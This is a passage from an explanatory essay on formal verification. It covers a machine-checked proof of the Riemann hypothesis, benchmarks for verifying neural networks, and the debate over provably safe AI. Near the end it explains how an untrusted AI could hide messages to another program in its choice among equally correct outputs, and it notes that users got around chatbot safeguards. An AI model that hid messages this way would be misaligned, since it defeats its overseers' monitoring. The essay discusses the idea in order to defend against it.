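Wang and colleagues compared more than 18,000 programs, so a miss of that kind was very unlikely. But planted bugs cover only the mistakes somebody thought of. They also point out that their tests never ran the whole formal definition of C. If the definition wrongly classed some valid programs as undefined, the compiler would still pass every test, but the theorem would not apply to those programs.

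### Several kernels and a 17-million-line proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. At 100 lines a day, one person would need 170,000 working days to read it.

The next day the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they checked the proof with Lean's own kernel and several independent ones. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The groups also ran these checks on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

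Using several kernels makes sense because, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Take the earlier example of 100,000 attempts and a one-in-100,000 bug. If a false proof has to get past two kernels whose bugs are unrelated, the chance falls from 63% to about

100,000 × (1/100,000)² = 1/100,000

The kernels may not be fully independent, since their developers all implement the same logic. More importantly, extra kernels don't help if someone has stated the wrong theorem, because every kernel checks that same theorem.

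The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, written ζ(s), which takes complex numbers as input. In ordinary mathematical language, the theorem is short:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

People also need to check the definition of ζ. The sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … has a finite value only when the real part of s is above 1, but the hypothesis concerns other values of s, so the library has to extend the function correctly. If the library defined ζ(s) as 1 everywhere, the function would never equal zero and the "Riemann hypothesis" would be trivial to prove.

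In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a Lean proof that another condition was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry" (Lean's usual placeholder for a missing proof). Within minutes, a reader replied with a line of the code whose comment described the zeta function as a stub.

Alpöge's proof is much better protected against this problem. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so neither he nor Claude chose the wording. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that the mathematician Sutherland found no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Sutherland also tested whether the result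 could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent.

By December 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. James Maynard, a leading number theorist, said that no human yet fully understood the proof. That matters a great deal to mathematicians, who want to know why the hypothesis is true. The owner of a verified program usually doesn't need to understand its proof, at least until the proof breaks and an agent can't repair it.

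### What people still have to read

Software proofs are reaching similar lengths. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, with an average of about 1.5 million lines of proof per library. People won't read proofs this long, and they don't need to if the checking is sound.

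People still have to read the main theorem, the definitions it depends on, its preconditions and the list of axioms. For software, they also have to read the description of the machine and check the unverified code that connects the program to everything else. In the Signal project, the specifications and machine description were only about 0.4% of the Lean code, but that is still far longer than the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and most of it is new. Mathematicians have long agreed on what the hypothesis means, whereas a software team may be writing down the intended behaviour for the first time.

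June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, the seL4 veterans who run Proofcraft, warn that letting AI write that part as well can give developers a false sense of security, Inc. Russia reports. Their company benefits when human expertise is valued, but the failures above support their warning. A developer who sees thousands of completed proofs may not suspect that the agent misinterpreted the task before it proved anything.

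The risk is smaller when people use AI-written specifications to look for bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus think this is an excellent way to find bugs, but that it doesn't yet show that the code is correct. An engineer can often confirm a reported bug by running the program, even if the specification was poor. If the agent reports no bugs, the engineer has to read the specification.

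## What has been proved about neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function, so in principle people can prove things about it, as they can about a sorting routine. A proof about a sorting routine can follow the programmer's reasons for each line, but training sets a network's weights without recording any reasons, so verifiers mostly have to work from the arithmetic alone. They can do this for some fairly large networks, although the properties they prove are narrow.

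### How a verifier handles a small network

Many networks consist mainly of units that take a weighted sum z of their inputs and output ReLU(z), which is the larger of z and 0. A unit is on when it passes z through unchanged and off when it outputs 0. This network has two units and one input, x, which lies between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. With so few units, a person can see that this is true. Up to x = 0.5 the second unit is off and y = x, and after that y stays at 0.5. A verifier needs a method that also works for thousands of units.

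The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value of each unit separately. The first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so

lowest y = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5

highest y = 1 − 0 = 1

These bounds are correct, but they can't prove that y ≤ 0.6. The upper bound combines the first unit's value at x = 1 with the second unit's value at x = 0.5 or below, although both units always receive the same x.

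The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem at x = 0.5, where the second unit switches on. In each half it knows which units are on, so it can replace them with linear formulas:

if x ≤ 0.5, then y = x − 0 = x ≤ 0.5

if x ≥ 0.5, then y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5

Both cases give y ≤ 0.6, which completes the proof. The proof needs the substitution as well as the split, because without the substitution, interval arithmetic on the upper half would still give a maximum of 1.

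Only the second unit needed a split, since the first is on for every positive x. With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ cases, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

Good verifiers therefore try to avoid splitting. For any slope a between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least a × z, which gives a bound on the example network without any cases:

y ≤ x − a × (x − 0.5)

With a = 0 this gives only y ≤ x, which allows y to reach 1. With a = 1 it gives y ≤ 0.5, which completes the proof. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, searches for good slopes automatically and splits a unit only when the resulting bounds are too loose. It then bounds each half and splits again if necessary, a method called branch and bound.

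A verifier can also cut the range of each input into pieces. This suits networks with few inputs, because cutting each of five inputs into ten pieces makes only 100,000 boxes. A network that takes a small colour photograph might have 3,072 inputs and would need 10³⁰⁷² boxes, so for images verifiers usually split the units instead.

### Why no method is fast on every network

In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that breaks a given property is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds a solution quickly in every case. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

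Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include a set of test problems that shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. If 1 means true and 0 means false, one unit can detect that this clause has failed:

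ReLU(c − a − b)

This unit equals 1 when c is true and a and b are false, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting one such unit per clause from 1 gives an output that equals 1 only when every clause holds. A few more units rule out in-between inputs such as 0.5. Proving that the output never reaches 1 amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every puzzle.

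Anybody can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but confirming that no counterexample exists may require checking an enormous number of cases.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, though, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 100 puzzles, the largest of which had 100 variables.

### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

Katz and colleagues also built Reluplex, a verifier that adapted a standard method for solving linear inequalities and postponed splitting units as long as possible. They tested it on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which give collision-avoidance advice to drones. Each network has 300 units, takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. This test was the field's first landmark because its results could matter to people for reasons other than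 testing a verifier.

The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems. Three tools solved them all, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds per problem.

Splitting did much of the work. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that computes linear bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139.

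### What the best verifier solved in 2026

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 problems, or about 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems concern two tiny networks that classify sentences, all of which it solved. Without them, its success rate was about 91%. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN also won the year before.

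These are its results on some of the main benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Shown false | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Limits on the advice across a range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Variants of a sentence get the right label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000–680,000 | Predictions break grid limits by no more than a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
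| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Robustness, in some cases to changes in one pixel | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are useful for comparing tools, but they don't estimate how much of a network's behaviour people can prove, because several benchmarks exclude problems that a simple method could already solve. The vision transformer set also excludes images for which a counterexample was found.

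A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the VGGNet-16 problems and only 61.5% of the transformer problems. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems change a single pixel, which leaves little doubt about whether most units are on or off. The transformer problems change every pixel slightly. Transformers also multiply computed values together and use curved functions, so fixing which units are on doesn't reduce the network to linear formulas.

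The designers had already made these transformers easier to verify by using only two or three layers and replacing one standard component. The transformers correctly classify about 60% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That may be a real advance, but it's hard to tell because the benchmark contains few or no known counterexamples, so it would seldom expose a false claim of proof. ACT also lost points for ten answers on other benchmarks.

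### How much the proved properties cover

Robustness is the property most often proved because its formula is the same for every classifier. A robustness proof covers one image and the images very close to it. The 139 proofs for the TinyImageNet classifier therefore cover 139 photographs and their close variants, but not other photographs the classifier might be given.

Some properties cover many more inputs. The ACAS Xu proofs hold for whole ranges of positions and speeds, and the properties in another benchmark concern every state that a control system can reach within set limits. These networks have only two to six inputs, so covering the whole range is feasible.

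Even then, a proof about control needs a world model. In one benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 68 of 80 statements about whether a controller keeps a drone stable. The benchmark models the drone's motion with a second neural network, trained to imitate the physics of a drone moving in two dimensions. The proofs don't establish how closely this network matches a real drone.

The sentence classifiers are the most relevant to people's concerns about chatbots. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical queries. Researchers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. They then found the smallest box containing those lists and checked whether the classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

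The answer was no for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, about 61%. Some of these failures may be harmless, because a box may contain points that no sentence would produce. A proof for a box doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside it. It also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, although most of the language processing happens there.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls such statements "properties" rather than "specifications". The distinction is sensible because none of them describes everything the network is supposed to do.

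### Training networks for proof

A team can train a new network to be easier to verify, but it can't restructure a finished one as Amazon's engineers restructured their authorization engine. Certified training penalizes the network when a method that takes little compute, such as interval arithmetic, can't rule out a wrong answer near a training image. The network learns to classify images in a way that makes wrong answers on nearby images easier to rule out.

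Researchers measure the result by certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues report these figures for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where brightness has 255 steps:

| Allowed change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
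|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 steps | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Ordinary networks have classified more than 95% of these photographs correctly for years. To get a guarantee against changes of eight steps, a user has to accept a network that misclassifies two in five unaltered photographs. CompCert's users also gave something up for a proof, but they lost only some program speed.

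The verifier's time limit hides part of the picture. At two steps, the wide network appears less robust than the standard one. If every unfinished case turned out to be robust, their certified accuracies would be

standard: 66.0% + 6.6% = 72.6%

wide: 60.3% + 14.3% = 74.6%

so the wide network might actually be the more robust of the two. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image. Across these networks and two others, it failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 cases, and these cases alone used almost 35 days of computing time.

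The way a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify, even when its behaviour stays the same. ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more undecided units while computing the same function. On a set of 120 problems that included such networks, the best two tools solved all 120, while SuperSimple solved 52. SMT proofs about ordinary software are also sensitive to how the problem is written.

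### What a verifier's answer leaves on trust

Most network verifiers return an answer without a proof that others can check. If α,β-CROWN reports that a property holds, the user must trust a large program that runs on a graphics processor. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, although this includes cases where a tool reported a counterexample but did not supply a valid one. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

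SobolBox shows why a test can't replace a proof. It looks for an input that breaks the property, and if it finds none among its samples, it may report that the property holds. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox gave two wrong answers on 21 problems about image-generating networks.

Rounding causes a different problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the real network rounds after every operation. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of breaking the property. One tool could therefore prove a property while another found a "counterexample" to it, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input, and an output that only comes close to breaking the property can no longer count against another tool's proof.

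*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses rounding by verifying the C code that runs a network. The largest network in its 912 test problems has 170,000 parameters, about 800 times fewer than VGGNet-16.

A verifier could instead supply a certificate for a separate program to check. In the two-unit example, suppose y were above 0.6 in the lower half. Then x > 0.6, because y = x there, but also x ≤ 0.5. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives 0 > 0.1, which is impossible. A certificate lists, for each case, how to combine the inequalities to reach a contradiction like this one.

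*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues) presents a checker for such certificates and a proof that the checker is sound. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require certificates from every tool. Each case is easy to check, but a certificate needs an entry for every case, so it can become extremely long.

### Proofs that use interpretability

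Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network do. If they can explain why a network gives the right answer, a proof might follow that explanation instead of checking the cases one by one.

A small transformer meant to output the largest of four integers, each from 0 to 63, has 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running it on all of them would establish its exact accuracy. If a researcher discovers that the network compares numbers in pairs and gives more weight to the larger one, the researcher has only 64², or 4,096, ordered pairs to check, but must also bound the effect of everything else the network does.

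In 2024 Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used this approach to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network. Small errors with no apparent pattern also accumulated as the proof moved through the network, which weakened the final bound. This is a serious obstacle for larger models, where much more of the computation is unexplained.

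*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related approach to BERT-tiny, a transformer with 4.4 million parameters that judges whether a review is positive, and to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million. The method estimates how quickly the output changes as the numbers representing the text change, then adds a safety margin. For GPT-2, the aim is to show that small changes to those numbers won't alter the predicted next token.

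These guarantees depend on a margin that the researchers adjusted after testing. With a multiplier of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the GPT-2 samples at one size of change, but some of its certificates were wrong. With a multiplier of 2, it certified 40%, and the researchers found no wrong certificates in 450 tests on the two models. That is encouraging evidence, but it doesn't amount to a proof. By the rule of thumb for tests without failures, an error rate of

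3 / 450 ≈ 0.7%

would still be compatible with the result, even if the tests were independent and would have caught every error.

The property is also less useful for text than for images, because a camera can easily record a pixel as slightly brighter but a user can't type a slightly different token. The changes in these tests are so small that the certified region probably contains no other real text.

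### The distance to frontier models

The developers of the leading closed models don't publish their sizes, but Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Compared with VGGNet-16, the largest network in the 2026 competition, that is

1,000,000,000,000 / 138,000,000 ≈ 7,200 times as many

Frontier language models are transformers, so the competition's vision transformers are a closer comparison. Kimi K2 has about 13 million times as many parameters as the larger of the two. α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the transformer problems unsolved.

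The difference in the properties matters more, because even a verifier that could handle a trillion parameters would need a precisely stated property to prove. Verifiers in the competition check whether a label stays the same or a number stays within limits. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A prompt of eight tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 allows about 4 × 10³⁷ possibilities. Nobody has a formula for which replies would be harmful.

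Some tools can handle larger networks by giving probabilistic guarantees instead of certain ones. For example, two tools from Vanderbilt University can run a network on sample inputs and calculate a range that should contain most future outputs. The guarantee depends on future inputs resembling the samples, an assumption that fails for a chatbot when someone deliberately searches for an unusual prompt.

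### Whether AI provers help

Donaldson doubts that AI can overcome state explosion in software, and the same doubt applies to networks if every case needs separate treatment.

He also raises an objection to his own argument, which is that searching for mathematical proofs is intractable in general too, yet AI has become good at it. His explanation is that writing a proof is more like programming than like solving a hard instance of an NP-complete problem.

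The main question is whether a short proof exists. Insertion sort works on infinitely many lists, but four steps are enough to prove that its output is in order. The AI-written proof that one part of ML-KEM always finishes also rests on a simple argument. AI provers are good at finding such arguments, but there may be none for a trained network. Most computer scientists believe that some true statements about trained networks have no short proof, and a better prover wouldn't help with those.

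Nobody knows how often that happens with networks people actually use. Training may produce regular structure that permits short proofs, as it did in part for the transformers that find the largest number. AI could then do the interpretability work, which is slow for people. It could also help design training methods that make such structure more common, although results from certified training suggest this could reduce accuracy.

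There is already good evidence that AI can build verifiers. The runner-up in the 2026 competition was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers counted none of its answers as incorrect. This supports Donaldson's suggestion that AI could speed up research on verification algorithms by making ideas easier to try. But Vibecheck mostly combines techniques that people had already developed, and it left 265 problems unsolved.

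No entrant described using a language model to write a proof about a particular network. A useful experiment would be to give AI provers the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN couldn't solve and ask for proofs that a small checker accepts. If the provers produced short arguments that branch and bound had not found, the comparison with programming would look much stronger.

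## The argument over proving AI safe

Verifiers can prove only narrow properties of a network's weights, so some researchers want to prove things about the system's actions instead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this approach its name. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Clark Barrett, who helped create the Reluplex verifier.

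The idea looks sound for machines whose surroundings engineers can already model. Its supporters have not yet shown that it can cover the harms that make people want a guarantee, many of which depend on how humans or living cells respond.

### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI, or each of its outputs, meets the specification within the world model.

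Suppose an AI system controls the heater of a chemical tank that must never go above 90 degrees. The world model doesn't have to predict the temperature exactly. It can give limits:

- With the heater on, the temperature rises by at most 3 degrees a minute.
- With the heater off, it doesn't rise.
- The sensor is never wrong by more than 1 degree.

Now put a small program, often called a gatekeeper, between the AI and the heater. Each minute it allows heating only if the sensor reads 85 or less. The true temperature T is then at most 86, and a minute later

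T ≤ 86 + 3 = 89

When the reading is above 85, the heater stays off and the temperature doesn't rise. A tank that starts at 89 degrees or below therefore never goes above 89.

The AI could be a network that nobody understands, because the proof doesn't depend on its weights. But the proof assumes that the limits are correct. If a faulty heater can add 5 degrees in a minute, the theorem is still true of the model but no longer guarantees that the real tank is safe.

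Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything the real tank can do and probably some things it can't. Where such limits can't be found, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper bound on the probability of harm.

### Levels of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
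|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound bound on failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

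The sorting routine comes close to level 5, the top of the world-model scale, because a proof that it sorts every list needs no facts about anything outside the computer. Level 4 would require a proof that the world model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A level 8 verifier can stop after a limited time and calculate how much it hasn't covered. A level 9 verifier gives a failure probability that is never too low. An ordinary formal proof is the case where that probability is zero. Automated red-teaming, in which one program searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, is at level 4.

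Developers' written rules for chatbots seem to fit level 2 of the specification scale, which covers rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. A system can mix levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser models of the people around it.

### Whether proof is needed and whether it is feasible

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, and that AI will soon make such proof feasible. These claims need separate evidence, because proof could be necessary but infeasible, in which case nobody could guarantee control.

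The case for necessity starts with the limits of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, apply long experience with safety-critical systems to AI. One of their examples of a safety target is a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of thumb for tests without failures, demonstrating that takes about

3 × 10⁹ hours ≈ 340,000 years

A million copies of an AI model could collect those hours in about four months. But if each copy failed at exactly the target rate, one of the million would fail every 1,000 hours, or roughly every six weeks.

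Anyone relying on tests also assumes that future use will resemble them. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car with a good record over a million miles. Other drivers then get used to it and start driving more aggressively around it, so the record no longer applies.

Attackers make this problem much worse. Suppose one prompt in a trillion makes a model misbehave. A million random tests have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding one, but an attacker who works out what such prompts look like may need only one attempt. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Safety against a strong adversary requires an argument that covers every input.

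But a capable adversary will also attack the proof's assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose verified hardware that reveals tampering, which means modelling still more of the physical world. A more capable adversary makes a proof more valuable, but also makes it harder to write a good enough world model.

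The forecast that AI would make proof feasible has held up well for software, where the proof about Signal's machine code took four weeks. There is much less evidence that AI can write good world models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write them as programs that represent uncertainty, which experts would then audit. Sceptics reply that biologists have worked for decades without getting close to a complete model of the human body, so AI systems of roughly human ability may not produce one quickly. Waiting for far more powerful AI to write the models would defeat the purpose of proving such AI safe.

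CompCert4Lean suggests another difficulty. Reviewers could find its empty theorem statements by comparing them with the original compiler, but a model of how people respond to advice has no original to compare it with.

Critics also complain that advocates cite the dangers of general AI to argue that guarantees matter, then cite closed industrial systems to argue that guarantees are possible. The complaint has some merit, since Dalrymple and colleagues' examples range from a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials to a "climate agent" whose plans would verifiably stabilise the climate.

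### The missing examples

A proof that a drone could never hurt anyone would be worth a lot of money to its manufacturer, even if nobody worried about AI. Sceptics argue that if such proofs were practical, somebody would have produced one by now. The guarantees engineers do have usually cover only the software. For example, engineers used formal tools to check the onboard program of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed.

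This argument is weak where the obstacle was the work needed to produce proofs. In 2023 somebody could have used it to dismiss the idea of a proof about all of Signal's protocol code, but that proof now exists. The argument is much stronger for drones and DNA, because making proofs easier to produce doesn't supply a description of gusts, bystanders or cells. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

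Supporters answer that engineers seldom need that much detail. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade without anyone having to simulate a bridge atom by atom. Google DeepMind similarly trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represents the soft rubber on its bat with a few extra springs, and the robot can beat many human players.

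These models are useful, but they don't come with guarantees. The bridge figure is an observed failure rate, and the table-tennis simulation has no proven limit on its error. Design rules for bridges also work partly because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. An AI system with the goal of making a bridge collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule and still fails.

### Moving the difficulty into the world model

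Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification and maintains a popular tool for testing programs, but he objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that large models' weights are intractable to reason about. This is less of a problem for a gatekeeper that checks actions. His better objection is that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that it matches the world.

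A formula from Dalrymple and colleagues makes the dependence clear. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a plan of n steps is safe according to the model. Then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps this gives

ε = 1/1,000: at least 37%

ε = 1/1,000,000: at least 99.9%

The value of ε has to come from observation or from engineers' knowledge of the system, not from the proof. By the earlier rule of thumb, supporting an ε of one in a million takes about three million observed steps without an error, in conditions like those the system will face. That is a lot of testing for a method meant to go beyond testing, although one well-tested model could be used for many plans.

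An AI that searches hard for good plans may also favor plans that rely on the model's mistakes, because a mistake can make a bad plan look excellent. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly accept that specifications may need to be highly accurate when the AI is good at planning.

They have several replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. One is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets outsiders inspect them. That is an advantage, but the reply, like Fetzer's argument against verification, applies equally to everything, so it doesn't show that writing the assumptions as mathematics is worth the labour.

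Another reply is that an AI must predict the world well to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, so if such an AI is possible, good world models are too. I doubt this does much to show that safety can be guaranteed, because an attacker needs to predict the result of only one plan, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the verifier might approve. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in weights that nobody can audit.

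Monitoring is a more practical answer. If the tank warms by 5 degrees in a minute, a monitor can detect that the world model is wrong and turn the heater off. The monitor checks the proof's assumptions, and the proof covers what follows from them, so it seems unfair to object, as some critics do, that a system with a real guarantee wouldn't need a monitor.

A short proof is enough for the tank because turning the heater off is always safe, so the gatekeeper has to check only one minute ahead. Supporters want to use the same structure elsewhere, letting a capable controller act freely as long as a simple backup can still recover. This works only where a safe state exists and the system can reach it in time. Turning off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway isn't safe, and a backup can't take back bad advice that a person has already read.

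Defenders of the approach now mostly concede that it doesn't suit chatbots, because ordinary language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. They are more hopeful about power grids, supply chains and computer security. When ARIA redirected its programme towards tools, it said it still believed in the original vision as much as before. Ammann's team then expected the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers can describe most of the relevant surroundings precisely.

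### Three versions of a safe DNA machine

The dispute over DNA synthesis machines, which make genetic sequences to order, is partly about what people want to prove. Hatfield-Dodds thought Tegmark and Omohundro were proposing that the machines verify each sequence as safe for humans. He said this would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Dalrymple and colleagues describe an easier goal as well, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. A strict way to achieve that is an approved list L, with the requirement that

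for every sequence s the machine makes, s is in L

Engineers could prove this about a machine's software, provided nobody can tamper with the hardware. Biologists would decide what belongs on the list, but the proof itself would contain no biology, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection doesn't apply to it.

It does apply to another of their examples, an AI agent that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. This agent would need a model that connects molecular structure to disease.

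Supporters have also suggested an intermediate rule that would reject any sequence whose proteins might help it enter a human cell. This cautious rule would block some useful gene therapies. Present methods can't apply it, and a sequence that passed could still do harm if somebody put it into cells by other means.

### Loopholes around a correct proof

Specifications for physical objects can be hard to make precise. In an online discussion of a bet about formally verified locks, one participant asked what would count as picking one, and whether a robot arm that took the key from the owner's pocket and opened the door would have picked the lock.

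A correct answer can also carry a hidden message. The sorting specification from the Texas teaching page lets records with the same key appear in any order. If a mailbox holds ten messages from one sender, an AI can choose among 10! = 3,628,800 correct orders, which conveys

log₂ 3,628,800 ≈ 21.8 bits

That is enough to spell any four-letter word. An untrusted AI could use such choices to pass instructions to another program while every output met the specification.

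Supporters propose requiring a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it, and that choice conveys at most one bit. This remedy suits sorting and arithmetic much better than planning or writing, where a task nearly always has many acceptable answers.

A user also has to know that the proof applies to the machine they are using. A manufacturer could prove one circuit safe and ship another, and someone using a chatbot online can't see which model is running. Cryptographic signatures and tamper-evident hardware could help, but users would have to trust or inspect those too.

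### What aircraft accidents suggest

Bloomfield and Rushby compare the guaranteed safe AI proposal with the process that engineers follow for critical systems such as autopilots. They find that the proposal includes only three of the process's eight steps.

| Step | Example for an aircraft | Explicit in guaranteed safe AI? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | Aerodynamics, weather and sensor faults | Yes |
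| 2. State what the system should do | Hold the altitude within a set range | No |
| 3. Look for hazards | The nose pitches down without a command | No |
| 4. Write safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | Yes |
| 5. Check that the requirements deal with the hazards | Ask what happens if a new fire-suppression system fails | No |
| 6. Specify how the system works | Design the control software | No |
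| 7. Verify it | Review, test or prove the code | Yes |
| 8. Make the overall case for safety | Argue that the aircraft can enter service | No |

They report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because verification failed, even though the industry uses very little formal verification. They instead trace failures to step 5, sometimes together with mistakes in earlier steps, and their main example is the 737 MAX. They accept that Dalrymple and colleagues may have left the other steps implicit, but consider steps 3, 5 and 8 the hardest and most prone to failure.

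Verification still matters for AI. The aircraft industry has slow, expensive, but effective ways of checking ordinary code. Nobody has an equivalent for learned models, whose operation people don't understand in detail. AI therefore shares aviation's problem with requirements and also has a verification problem that aviation has largely solved.

Requirements are also harder to write for general-purpose models. A system's hazards depend on where people use it, which is why the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but doesn't certify software separately. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to run a chemical plant.

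Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, which are simple, thoroughly checked components that keep a system within safe limits. Operators can protect a nuclear reactor's core by measuring a few quantities, such as pressure, temperature and flow, without modelling everything inside it. The tank's gatekeeper is also a guard, so these critics and the advocates of guaranteed safe AI disagree less than it seems. They differ mainly over how much of the world a guard can be expected to model.

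### How far the comparison with software holds

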